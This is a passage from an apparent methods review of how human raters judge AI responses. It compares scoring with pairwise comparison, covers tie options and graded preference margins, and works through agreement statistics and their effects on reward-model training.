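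The workshop's organisers made ranking their standard format, but judges were less consistent in each of the next five years than in 2007. Denkowski and Lavie report a within-rater kappa for ranking of 0.62 in 2007, 0.54 in 2008 and 0.56 in 2009. Graham and colleagues report 0.60 in 2010, 0.56 in 2011 and 0.46 in 2012. The 2012 figure is no better than the one for adequacy scores in 2007. The judges and the systems changed from year to year, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Denkowski and Lavie attribute the early decline to a growing number of similar systems. If they are right, making the items more alike can reduce consistency by about as much as ranking improves it. AI developers face the same problem when they compare two versions of one model.

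### Scores and preferences for AI responses

Most studies of AI responses have not measured repeatability. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs of AI responses from an Anthropic dataset. Half of the pairs tested helpfulness and half tested harmlessness. Two students judged each pair. Each student scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion and in a different order, compared the same responses in pairs, choosing A, B or neither.

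Between-rater agreement was nearly the same in both formats. After the researchers converted the scores into preferences, kappa was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for direct comparisons. (This was a weighted kappa, with "neither" counted as midway between A and B.) The raw figures show more of a difference:

| Two students judging the same pair | Scores, recoded | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | 54% | 59% |
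| One chose a response, the other chose neither | 32% | 22% |
| Chose opposite responses | 14% | 19% |

Direct comparison produced more exact matches than separate scoring, but also more outright conflicts. This fits the objection that a comparison pushes raters to choose one response when the merits of the two are hard to weigh. Raters who score each response separately can avoid choosing by giving both the same score.

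Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that neither format gives better data, but their sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage. With 720 pairs, the five-point lead in exact matches has a margin of error of about five points, so the true lead could be anywhere from zero to ten points.

The students' answers in one format agreed with their own answers in the other with a kappa of 0.50. They gave matching answers on 60% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on 12%. On the other 28%, they favoured a response in one format and neither in the other. Students therefore agreed with themselves across formats somewhat better than they agreed with each other in the same format.

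Dsouza and Kovatchev take the 0.50 as a sign that scores and comparisons measure somewhat different things, but ordinary inconsistency could also explain it. The translation judges reached kappas of only about 0.54 to 0.62 when they repeated the same format, though they judged different material from the students' and the kappas were unweighted. The students never repeated either format, so the experiment can't show whether the 0.50 reflects a difference between formats or students changing their minds. It also can't show which format is more repeatable.

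Collecting both kinds of judgment did not improve agreement. Krippendorff's alpha stayed at 0.40 when the researchers pooled the preferences with those implied by the scores.

An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), reported a much larger conflict between scores and comparisons. It collected human scores from 1 to 7 and human comparisons for the same AI responses, and the two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. If A, B and "equal" were equally common answers, kappa would be only about 0.13.

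The 58% includes every mismatch involving "equal", so it is not a reversal rate. For example, scores of 6 and 6 conflicted with a preference for A. Such cases were probably common, since about 80% of responses scored above 4 and many got the top score. Bansal and colleagues also found that people saw the responses in conflicting pairs as closer in quality, but they did not attribute every conflict to close calls. In some pairs, people gave the higher score to the response with more information but chose the more accurate one when they saw both.

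The rating format can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of several responses from the same chatbot. When people evaluated the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks led the original chatbot's responses by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model's picks led by 5.3. When people used scores instead, the comparison-trained model's picks led by 4 points and the score-trained model's by 5. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

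### Experts judging paintings

Comparison did better in a study of Chinese paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three types of painting. Each specialist judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They scored every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

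The main result is that raters agreed with each other more when comparing than when scoring. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several people's rankings match on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The advantage of comparing was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colour. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, where developers often ask which response is better overall.

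But the figures compare a ranking built from hundreds of judgments with one built from 50. The researchers ranked the paintings from each expert's comparisons using Elo, a method from chess that raises a painting's rating when it wins and lowers it when it loses. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons, so an occasional careless choice had little effect on its rank. In the scoring format, each painting got only one score, so a careless score directly changed its rank. A five-point scale also can't fully order 50 paintings, however consistent the expert is. One expert gave 81% of the paintings a 1 or a 5, so those scores did little to separate them.

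Zhao and colleagues checked agreement on individual pairs, before any aggregation. They converted each expert's scores into preferences on the same 612 pairs that the experts had compared directly. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted scores, and agreement was higher for direct comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and 28.7% when scoring.

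This control equalizes the number of preferences, but the preferences converted from scores still rest on only 50 scores per quality. Another check equalized the number of experts. A single expert's ranking correlated with the full panel's at 0.860 on average in the comparison format and 0.791 in the scoring format. This check did not adjust for the extra comparisons each expert made.

The order of the tasks may also have helped comparison. All the experts scored first, so they already knew the paintings when they began comparing. A better design would have had half of them compare first. The researchers did give scorers a set of reference paintings for each score level, which stayed available throughout. Comparison still did better, so its advantage probably wasn't only due to scorers forgetting what a 4 looks like.

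The repeated judgments in this study don't show whether experts were more consistent when comparing responses or when scoring them. Each expert repeated 30 comparisons, with at least ten other pairs in between, and their agreement with their own earlier choices ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%. The experts also repeated ten scores, but Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for those.

The experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours scoring, or roughly seven hours per expert for comparing and half an hour for scoring. Averaging scores from more people would have produced a reliable ranking in less time. Two experts' rankings had an average correlation of 0.621 when they scored and 0.739 when they compared. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of two raters, 2r / (1 + r), gives 0.77 for the scores. By that estimate, two experts' averaged scores would be slightly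 more reliable than one expert's comparisons and take about one hour in total instead of seven.

Fewer comparisons would have narrowed the cost difference. In a trial with an AI judge, the ranking had settled well before all 612 pairs were compared. Averaging two people's ratings also doesn't make either person more consistent, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to model one user's preferences.

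### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the painting study and Dsouza and Kovatchev's study disappears when repeatability is measured on individual pairs. Kappa was higher for comparison than for scoring by 0.07 with paintings and 0.02 with AI responses, and the uncertainty range for the AI figure includes 0.07. The two studies used different versions of kappa, so these differences are only roughly comparable.

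If the difference is real, the raters and instructions could explain it. The painting specialists judged one named quality at a time and had written descriptions of each level. The students had an hour of training, and Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of interpretations. If one student cares most about safety and another about helpfulness, they will disagree in either format, because comparison can remove differences in how people use a scale but not in what they value.

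Agreement between raters also depends on how close the compared items are. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions matched images. Between-rater kappa was 0.69 for scores converted into preferences and 0.85 for comparisons between different images with their captions. But the two items in those comparisons differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, which made most choices obvious. When people compared two captions for the same image, the average difference was 1.16 points and kappa was 0.78. Each person answered only ten questions per format, and the pairs implied by their scores were not the pairs they compared, so the study is weak evidence about how the format itself affects agreement.

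Even careful raters can be inconsistent when they compare AI responses of similar quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had qualified people compare complex, high-quality responses and found high rates of inconsistency and preference cycles. The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also came from comparisons, but that study did not test a scoring format.

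A proper test would have the same people score and compare the same AI responses, with the two tasks in random order, and repeat both a week or two later. None of these AI studies did that. For now, results from the translation workshop suggest that comparison makes raters modestly more consistent with themselves. It is uncertain how much of that gain carries over to long AI responses, because a rater has to remember one response while reading the other.

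### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers, but not how good either one is. If a rater prefers A to B, both could be excellent or useless. When both responses recommend dangerous doses of a drug, the rater still picks a winner, and a reward model trained on that choice learns only that the winner is better. Even a tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or bad.

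The problem remains when researchers add up many comparisons. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that a system can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. For example, a chatbot that words its answers slightly better than another on 95% of questions but gives dangerous advice on the rest would win 95% of comparisons. Scoring each answer would at least show that some of them deserved the lowest score.

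Average scores can rank two systems in the wrong order even if the rater is perfectly consistent. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that rounding can cause this. For example, a rater might always round up to the next whole number. If System X's responses are all worth 3.9, its average score is 4. If half of System Y's responses are worth 3.1 and half are worth 4.1, they score 4 and 5. Y then averages 4.5 and ranks above X, although its responses are worth only 3.6 on average.

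People comparing responses may also favor length over quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people comparing AI outputs matched the intended order of quality better than people scoring them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73. But about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Longer responses may sometimes be better, but a repeat test can't show whether they were.

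Denkowski and Lavie also object that conflicting rankings cancel each other out, whereas researchers can average conflicting scores. This is a smaller problem for AI training because a dissenting vote still carries information. In the standard reward formula, three votes for A and one for B imply a smaller difference in reward than four votes for A.

Scoring a few items can restore an absolute scale. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn the painting comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. With comparisons alone, the two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. The difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers fixed the scale using three to six paintings per group whose scores the experts had largely agreed on. AI developers could likewise score a small sample of responses. They could also ask raters after each comparison whether the preferred response is acceptable,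 which would catch pairs in which both responses are bad but would add a few seconds per pair.

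## Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

In a forced choice, a rater has to pick one of two responses even when they seem equally good, and she may well pick the other next time. A tie option lets her answer honestly that neither is better, but it also adds a new way to be inconsistent, because she can call a tie today and pick a winner next week.

### How a tie option affects repeat agreement

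A simple model from the study of perception captures both effects. Each time a rater reads a pair, she forms an impression, X, of how much better Response A is than Response B. X varies between readings, following a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 1. With a tie option, she picks A if X is above a threshold t, B if X is below −t, and a tie otherwise. In a forced choice, she picks A if X is above zero and B otherwise. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, develop a more general version in which the two thresholds can lie at different distances from zero.

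Suppose A is slightly better, with d = 0.25. In a forced choice, the rater picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. Her repeat agreement is 0.60² + 0.40², or 52%, and the other 48% of repeats are reversals. Now suppose she has a tie option and a threshold of 0.5. She picks A 40% of the time, B 23% and a tie 37%. Her repeat agreement is 0.40² + 0.23² + 0.37², or 35%. She picks A once and B once in 2 × 0.40 × 0.23, or 18%, of repeats, and these are the reversals. In the remaining 47%, she calls a tie once and picks a winner once.

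Her impressions are equally noisy in both cases. The tie option makes her look less consistent by repeat agreement and more consistent by reversals. The result also depends on how close the responses are and how readily she calls a tie:

| Pair | Threshold | Agreement, forced choice | Agreement, tie option | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals, tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better (d = 0.25) | 0.5 | 52% | 35% | 48% | 18% |
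| Evenly matched (d = 0) | 1.5 | 50% | 76% | 50% | 1% |
| A clearly better (d = 2) | 0.5 | 96% | 87% | 4% | 1% |

In this model, a tie option always reduces reversals, because the rater picks each response less often. It raises repeat agreement only when she calls ties very often, and occasional ties lower it even on evenly matched pairs. If she calls ties at rate T on such a pair and splits her other answers equally, her repeat agreement is T² + (1 − T)²/2. This is 50% when T is zero, falls to 33% when T is one third, and returns to 50% when T reaches two thirds.

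Whether a tie option makes raters more consistent depends on how consistency is measured. Counting reversals, where a rater prefers one response and later the other, suits a developer who mainly worries about contradictory labels, and the tie option will look good on that measure. If a developer needs raters to give the same answer each time, the tie option will probably hurt, unless most pairs are nearly equal and raters are willing to call them ties.

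Allowing ties reduces reversals mostly because the rater picks a winner less often. When the rater with d = 0.25 and t = 0.5 picks a winner on both occasions, she still contradicts herself 46% of the time, compared with 48% in the forced choice. Her 76% agreement on evenly matched pairs isn't evidence of consistent judgment either, because if every pair in a set were evenly matched, chance agreement would also be 76% and kappa would be zero.

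### When the threshold moves

Allowing ties also lets a rater change her answer without changing her impression of the responses. She may think A is slightly better on both Monday and Friday, but choose A on Monday and call a tie on Friday because she has become stricter about what counts as a difference. Forced choice avoids this inconsistency because she doesn't have to decide how large a difference must be to count.

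If the rater with d = 0.25 uses a threshold of 0.2 in one session and 0.8 in the next, her repeat agreement is 29%, compared with 35% at a steady threshold of 0.5. Reversals hardly change, at 17%. The easiest sign to spot is her tie rate, which rises from 15% to 56%. Anyone running a repeat test with ties should therefore compare each rater's tie rate across sessions before attributing low agreement to noisy impressions. Thresholds probably differ between people too, since raters in the translation study described earlier used ties at very different rates.

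Forced choice makes an undecided rater guess. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that people often guess with a bias towards one position, and that forced-choice data mix these guesses with real judgments. Suppose the same rater, with a threshold of 0.5, always clicks the left-hand response when undecided. If A is on the left both times, her repeat agreement is 65%. If the responses swap places, it is 45%. With a tie option, she could report her indecision, and the habit would not affect her picks.

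The opposite worry is that raters will call ties to avoid weighing qualities such as accuracy and tone, especially if they are paid by the item. A rater who calls a tie on 90% of pairs regardless of what they contain, and picks at random on the rest, would look consistent on a repeat test, with about 82% agreement and almost no reversals. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same sum, would reveal the habit.

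### Preferences between identical samples

Product testers have studied the tie option by giving people two identical food samples, so that "no preference" is the only accurate answer. ASTM's *E2263*, a standard for preference tests, covers both tests that offer a "no preference" option and tests that require people to pick a sample, even at random.

Most people who compare two identical products report a preference, even when they can call a tie. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 consumers. When the form had a single "no preference" option, about 30% of people comparing identical potato chips chose it, regardless of its position on the response sheet. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs* also found that a majority reported false preferences, and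 Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, note that the share can depend on the type of product.

The share of people choosing "no preference" depended heavily on the form's design. It rose to as much as 60% when Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of the option instead of one. These figures describe groups, so they don't measure how consistent each person was. But if each person followed the threshold model, with the remaining answers split evenly between the samples, a tie rate of 30% would give repeat agreement of about 34%, with reversals on about a quarter of repeats. At a tie rate of 60%, agreement would be 44% and reversals 8%. The tie rate would have to reach two thirds for repeat agreement to match that of a forced choice.

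People asked which of two samples they prefer may assume that the samples differ, and raters of AI responses could easily assume the same. But a person tasting chips judges a few pairs, while a rater may judge hundreds, so raters are probably more tempted to call ties to save effort. The food studies are good evidence that people underuse a tie option when they are fresh, but they provide little evidence about how raters use it at the end of a long shift.

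Testers can find people who avoid answering "no preference" by giving them two identical products to compare. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, report that removing these people greatly shrinks the sample, although fewer have to be removed when some of the answers are about buying the product instead of liking it. A rater comparing AI responses can see at a glance that two texts are identical, so a lightly reworded copy would be a better test. Two answers from the same model wouldn't work, because one may be better than the other.

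### Experiments with and without a tie option

The most direct evidence on within-rater consistency comes from hearing aid research. In *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences*, Punch, Rakerd and Amlani (2001) had 15 people with normal hearing compare nine sound settings, two at a time, while listening to speech over background noise. Each person did this both as a forced choice and with a "no preference" option. The two formats tended to produce the same favourite setting, but listeners' favourites were significantly more repeatable when they could choose "no preference".

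This result is encouraging, and it doesn't conflict with the threshold model. The improvement was in the overall favourite, which depends on many comparisons, so switching between a tie and a pick on one pair doesn't necessarily change it. But when two settings are close, random picks between them can determine which one becomes the favourite. The nearest equivalent for AI would be choosing the best of several responses to one prompt. Raters would have to weigh several qualities, whereas these listeners judged only speech intelligibility. The sample was also small, at 15 people.

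Image researchers seldom offer a "not sure" option, although *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) did, partly to spare people stress and fatigue. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (2023), Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues tested whether the option helps. They used images of dots so that every question had a right answer. Crowd workers saw two images side by side for five seconds, one with 300 dots and the other with 302 to 340, and were asked which had more. Each worker answered 40 questions with the option and 40 without it, in random order. The researchers excluded 19 workers who failed checks or skipped too many questions, leaving 235.

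Each "not sure" counted as half a correct answer and half a wrong one. When workers could answer "not sure", the share of correct answers followed the true number of dots more closely (a rank correlation of 0.87, against 0.83 without the option), and a standard model of perception fitted the data better. Workers also found the task slightly less mentally demanding, with a median of 75 out of 100 instead of 77.5, though the overall workload score didn't change significantly. No dot pattern appeared twice, so the experiment measured validity and not within-rater consistency.

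The published counts also support forced choice. Workers answered "not sure" 931 times out of 9,332, or 10%. They gave 6,695 correct answers when they had to choose and 6,092 when they could opt out, a difference of 603. If the option changed nothing else, about 65% of the answers that became "not sure" would have been correct under forced choice. This rough estimate suggests that many undecided workers still leaned toward the correct answer. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), observers who had to choose picked the uncompressed image over the compressed one 66.8% of the time, and a rating scale was worse at detecting such small differences.

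The dot experiment shows little sign that workers chose "not sure" just to avoid deciding. They chose it on 14% of the hardest questions (302 dots against 300) and 6% of the easiest (340 against 300). Some uncertainty was reasonable even on the easiest questions, because workers without that option got 14% of them wrong.

A worker is unsure about dots because the difference is small, but a rater may be unsure about two AI responses because they differ a lot, as when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. A forced choice in that case depends on how much weight the rater decides to give accuracy, which may change, rather than on a faint perception of the right answer.

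### Ties between AI models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two AI models, ties are more common when the models are closely matched. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above about 23%. Tie rates tended to be higher for pairs with smaller margins (correlation −0.575), where the margin is the distance between one model's share of the votes for a winner and 50%. Among pairs with margins of ten percentage points or less, the median tie rate was 21.1%.

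This pattern matches the threshold model's prediction and is some evidence that users call ties for the right reason. If people clicked "tie" only to get through the task, the tie rate would have little to do with the models. But the votes come from many users judging different prompts, so they don't measure within-rater consistency or between-rater agreement.

Users still picked a winner in nearly four fifths of votes on the closest models. Some of them may have been finding differences where there were none, like the people tasting identical chips. But two models can also be level overall because each is clearly better on half the prompts, and the tie rate for a pair of models can't show which explanation is right. It does suggest how allowing ties would affect a repeat test. If raters called a tie 21% of the time on evenly matched responses, the statistical model predicts that they would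 repeat their verdict about 36% of the time and reverse it about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for both in a forced choice.

Tie rates from different websites may not be comparable either. Lee notes that BigCodeArena, where people compare AI-written programs, offers both "Tie" and "Both Bad". If raters respond to extra options as the potato chip tasters did, they will decline to pick a winner more often there than on a site with one tie button, even when the responses are equally close in quality. The "Both Bad" option does let raters tell developers that both responses were bad, which they couldn't do with a single tie button.

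### Agreement after dropping ties

Researchers sometimes leave ties out when they calculate agreement, which can make raters look much more consistent. The rater with d = 0.25 and t = 0.5 gives the same answer on 35% of repeats. Her agreement is 54% if we count only the repeats on which she picks a winner both times. That calculation discards 61% of her repeats, including every one on which she switched between a tie and a pick. It also raises chance agreement from 34% to 50%, so much of the apparent gain comes from having two options instead of three.

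Dropping ties can also raise agreement between raters on AI responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who could answer "neither", agreed on 59% of direct comparisons and chose opposite responses on 19%. Dropping every pair on which either student answered "neither" could raise agreement to as much as 59 / (59 + 19), or 76%. The true figure would be lower if some of the matching answers were "neither". The same calculation for the students' separate scores gives up to 79%, so dropping ties could change which format appears to produce more agreement.

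Allowing ties can also raise repeat agreement. On evenly matched pairs with a threshold of 1.5, repeat agreement is 76% with ties and 50% without them, because raters who can't call a tie have to pick at random. *LLMAdBench* warns that two AI judges that often answer "tie" can have high raw agreement even if they rarely agree on which items are ties. Readers can interpret repeat agreement properly only if researchers report how often raters repeated a pick, repeated a tie, switched between a pick and a tie, and reversed a pick.

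Dropping ties also makes one model's lead over another look larger. For a close pair of Arena models, at the tenth percentile, Lee calculated a margin of 13.3 percentage points without ties, 10.5 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side, and 9.3 when ties counted against one of the models. The number of judgments needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the margin, so counting ties as half-votes requires about 60% more judgments than dropping them.

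### Fewer labels or noisier ones

A forced choice produces a usable label for every comparison, though the label is arbitrary when the responses are evenly matched. Random errors partly cancel out when a developer trains a reward model on many pairs, but errors caused by raters' habits don't. If undecided raters tend to pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to favour length from pairs in which neither response was better.

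A tie option leaves fewer decisive labels. If developers discard ties, the rater who calls them on 37% of comparisons supplies only 63 labels per 100 comparisons, and her usable labels per hour fall in proportion unless calling ties saves her time. But her remaining labels are more reliable, because she picks a winner only when her impression is strong enough.

Lee's formula makes it possible to compare these effects. To have a 90% chance of detecting that raters favour one response, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2.63 / δ² decisive judgments, where δ is the margin as a fraction. The table applies this to judgments of pairs with d = 0.25:

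| | Forced choice | Ties, threshold 0.5 | Ties, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of decisive judgments | 60% | 64% | 73% |
| Decisive judgments needed | 270 | 136 | 52 |
| Comparisons needed, including ties | 270 | 216 | 356 |
| A's share if ties count as half a vote each | 60% | 59% | 53% |

Raters who call ties in moderation would reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs by a fifth, while raters who call them too readily would increase it by nearly a third. These figures assume that each rater's threshold for calling a tie stays the same. Lee describes dropping ties as the best case for detecting a difference. That is true for each remaining judgment, but the developer also pays for the ties, so the number of comparisons is a better guide to cost. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana likewise found in simulations that three answer options gave more accurate estimates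 than two from the same number of trials, assuming their model was correct.

Splitting ties evenly avoids discarding them but understates real differences, as the last row of the table shows. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reached the same conclusion by simulating observers whose thresholds varied. Splitting ties narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimates consistently too small, and the bias outweighed the gain in precision. The guide therefore advises users of its software, which can't model ties, against offering a "no preference" option.

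Developers can instead use a formula that treats a tie as a third outcome. *LLMAdBench* uses one that gives each option a strength, v, and adds a number, ν, for how readily people call ties. Leaving out its correction for presentation order, the probability of a tie is:

P(tie) = ν√(v_A v_B) / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B))

With ν = 0.5, two equally strong responses tie 20% of the time. If A is nine times as strong as B, they tie 13% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the two strengths are close, and the developer doesn't have to discard it or count it as half a vote for each side. Zhao and colleagues, whose experts could also call ties, used the same approach to check their rankings of paintings. The approach still uses a single ν for everyone, so it will fit badly for both a rater who calls a tie on a third of pairs and one who never does. Estimating ν separately for each rater would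 help, if each has judged enough pairs.

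## Should raters say how much better one response is?

With a graded margin, the rater reports which response is better and by how much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used five answers: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, and B much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), used six, with "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for each response and no tie. Adding a tie would make that a seven-point scale. With a slider, the rater can mark any point between two extremes.

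A graded margin combines two judgments, which response is better and by how much, and a rater can be consistent in one but not the other. If she answers "A much better" today and "A slightly better" next week, her preference has weakened but not reversed.

### Why strong preferences should repeat more often

The threshold model used for ties also applies here. Suppose a rater can't choose a tie, and says "much better" when she perceives a difference of more than 1 in either direction and "slightly better" otherwise. Half of her pairs are close (d = 0.25) and half are clear (d = 1.5).

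| | Close pairs | Clear pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side on a repeat | 52% | 88% | 70% |
| Same side and same strength | 29% | 54% | 41% |

After answering "much better", the rater picks the same side again 80% of the time, compared with 59% after "slightly better". One reason is that about two thirds of her "much better" answers come from clear pairs. The other is that when her impression of a clear pair falls on the wrong side of zero, it is usually close to zero, so she tends to record the mistake as a slight preference.

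When the rater also says how much better a response is, her exact repeat agreement drops from 70% to 41% (bottom row of the table), since each new boundary is another place where she can waver. Having more options reduces chance agreement, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because kappa, which corrects for chance, also falls from 0.39 to 0.22. If she becomes stricter about "much better", the strengths she reports change, but she still prefers the same responses. A shift in her tie threshold, however, can turn a pick into a tie. A developer who uses only which response raters prefer therefore loses nothing by asking for strengths, unless the extra question changes how raters choose or slows them down.

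### The three-day repeat test

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether raters repeat strong preferences more often. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Same side on the repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

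The result is in the expected direction, but the test was small. The 15-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to 37 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. That interval treats the 75 judgments as independent, but they came from only ten people, some of whom may be more consistent than others, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. All 75 first answers favoured one response, and a repeat counted as consistent only if the person preferred the same response again. An answer of "about the same" therefore counted as a failure, as did a reversal. The paper doesn't report how many failures were ties. In the main data, people called ties on 148 of 821 comparisons, or 18%. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the 24 failures would be ties, and people would have reversed themselves on only about 14% of repeats.

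Ties could explain the whole gap between strong and slight preferences. Each group had 12 failures, but slight preferences probably turned into ties more often, because "about the same" is the next option after "slightly better". If six of the slight failures and two of the strong ones were ties, the reversal rates would be 21% and 22%.

It is also unclear whether the slight preferences were repeatable. A rater who answered at random the second time, choosing a tie 18% of the time, would pick the original side 41% of the time. The 95% interval for 17 out of 29 runs from about 41% to 74%, so its lower end is about the rate expected from random answers.

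The overall 68.0% is probably a little high for this kind of material. "Much better" made up 61% of the repeated preferences but only 43% of those in the main data. Reweighting the two rates to match the main data gives about 65%. The test counted only which response people preferred, so it doesn't show how often they repeated the strength of a preference.

### What it costs to drop weak preferences

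Because the slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the strong ones. That left 291 pairs from 821 judgments, so each usable pair took an average of 2.8 judgments to collect. The pairs they kept also tend to be easier to judge. The reward model predicted people's choices on these pairs with 72.8% accuracy, and it would probably do worse on pairs where people saw only a slight difference.

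Discarding slight preferences also wastes information. In the forced-choice model, a label's value for estimating an average preference is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which equals 2r − 1, where r is repeat agreement. This is 0.48 for the strong preferences and 0.17 for the slight ones, so a slight preference is worth a little over a third of a strong one. The 382 discarded slight preferences would then be worth about 140 strong ones, or nearly a third of the total. This estimate ignores ties and depends on only 29 repeats, but it suggests giving slight preferences less weight instead of discarding them.

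Wang and colleagues tried this with the HelpSteer2 preferences. They coded the three strengths as 1, 2 and 3, and compared three ways of training a reward model. If m is the strength and R the reward, the quantities that training minimizes are:

- Direction only: −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))
- Margin: −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected) − m)
- Weighted: −m log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

The margin version pushes the two rewards further apart when the rater states a stronger preference. The weighted version counts a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" pair.

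RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Accuracy was 91.5% with direction only, 91.5% with the margin and 92.7% with weighting. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores, the figures were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. Strength labels seem to contain some useful information, but weighting by them raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Each label was an average of three people's answers, and a single rater's labels would be noisier.

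Some of the same researchers later stopped using RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that top models were already scoring close to the maximum and that quirks in the benchmark's format could reveal the right answer.

### Agreement before and after filtering

The HelpSteer papers report high agreement on graded margins, but the figures measure agreement between raters, and the researchers calculated most of them after removing disagreements. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. An earlier paper, *HelpSteer2* (2024), also kept the three closest ratings for its five-point scores, which its contractor then reviewed. The table shows weighted kappa, with disagreements penalized by the square of their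 size.

| Dataset | Judgment | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness score | 0.465 | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded margin | 0.489 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded margin | Not reported | 0.890 |

Before filtering, raters agreed about as well on graded margins as on scores. HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out 10% of the pairs, which raised kappa. It then dropped the 22% whose average margin rounded to zero, which raised kappa again, to 0.878.

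This kind of filter produces high agreement almost regardless of how people answer. If five people chose among the six options at random, at least three would favor the same response. Answers favoring the same response are never more than two points apart, so every pair of responses would pass the filter, and the three closest answers would have a weighted kappa of nearly 0.9. The filter is stricter when only three or four people judge a pair, and the unfiltered figure of 0.489 shows that the real raters were not guessing. But the filtered figures are poor evidence of how well people agree on how much better one response is.

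Unfiltered figures from other analyses are lower. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for graded margins in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of AI responses, where raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. It reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with each rater's margin calculated from the difference between their two scores.

The filter also affects a test of whether strong preferences predict another person's choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) set aside one rater's answer from HelpSteer3 pairs and checked whether it matched the other raters' choice when they agreed on which response was better. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference strength was 1.5 or less, and exactly 100% of the time above that, across 3,929 answers.

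However, the dataset's filter guarantees the 100%. If the other two raters average more than 1.5 in favour of A, at least one of them must have answered 2 or 3. The third answer must be within two points of that, and since there is no zero option, it must also favour A. In the filtered data, the third rater can disagree about direction only when the other two both said "slightly better". A fair test would need the answers the researchers removed.

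Preference strength tracks other measures of how far apart two responses are. In HelpSteer2-Preference, it correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. But raters scored both responses just before comparing them, so they may have chosen a strength to match their scores. When the two scores were equal, raters overall still preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

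Words such as "slightly" may also mean different things to different groups. In HelpSteer3, raters from the company Scale AI most often produced an average of "better", while those from another company, Translated, produced averages clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's raters had easier prompts, on which the models differed less. If training is the reason, a developer who pools the two groups and weights pairs by strength would give Scale AI's raters more influence only because they were trained to give stronger judgments.

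### Scoring both responses and then choosing

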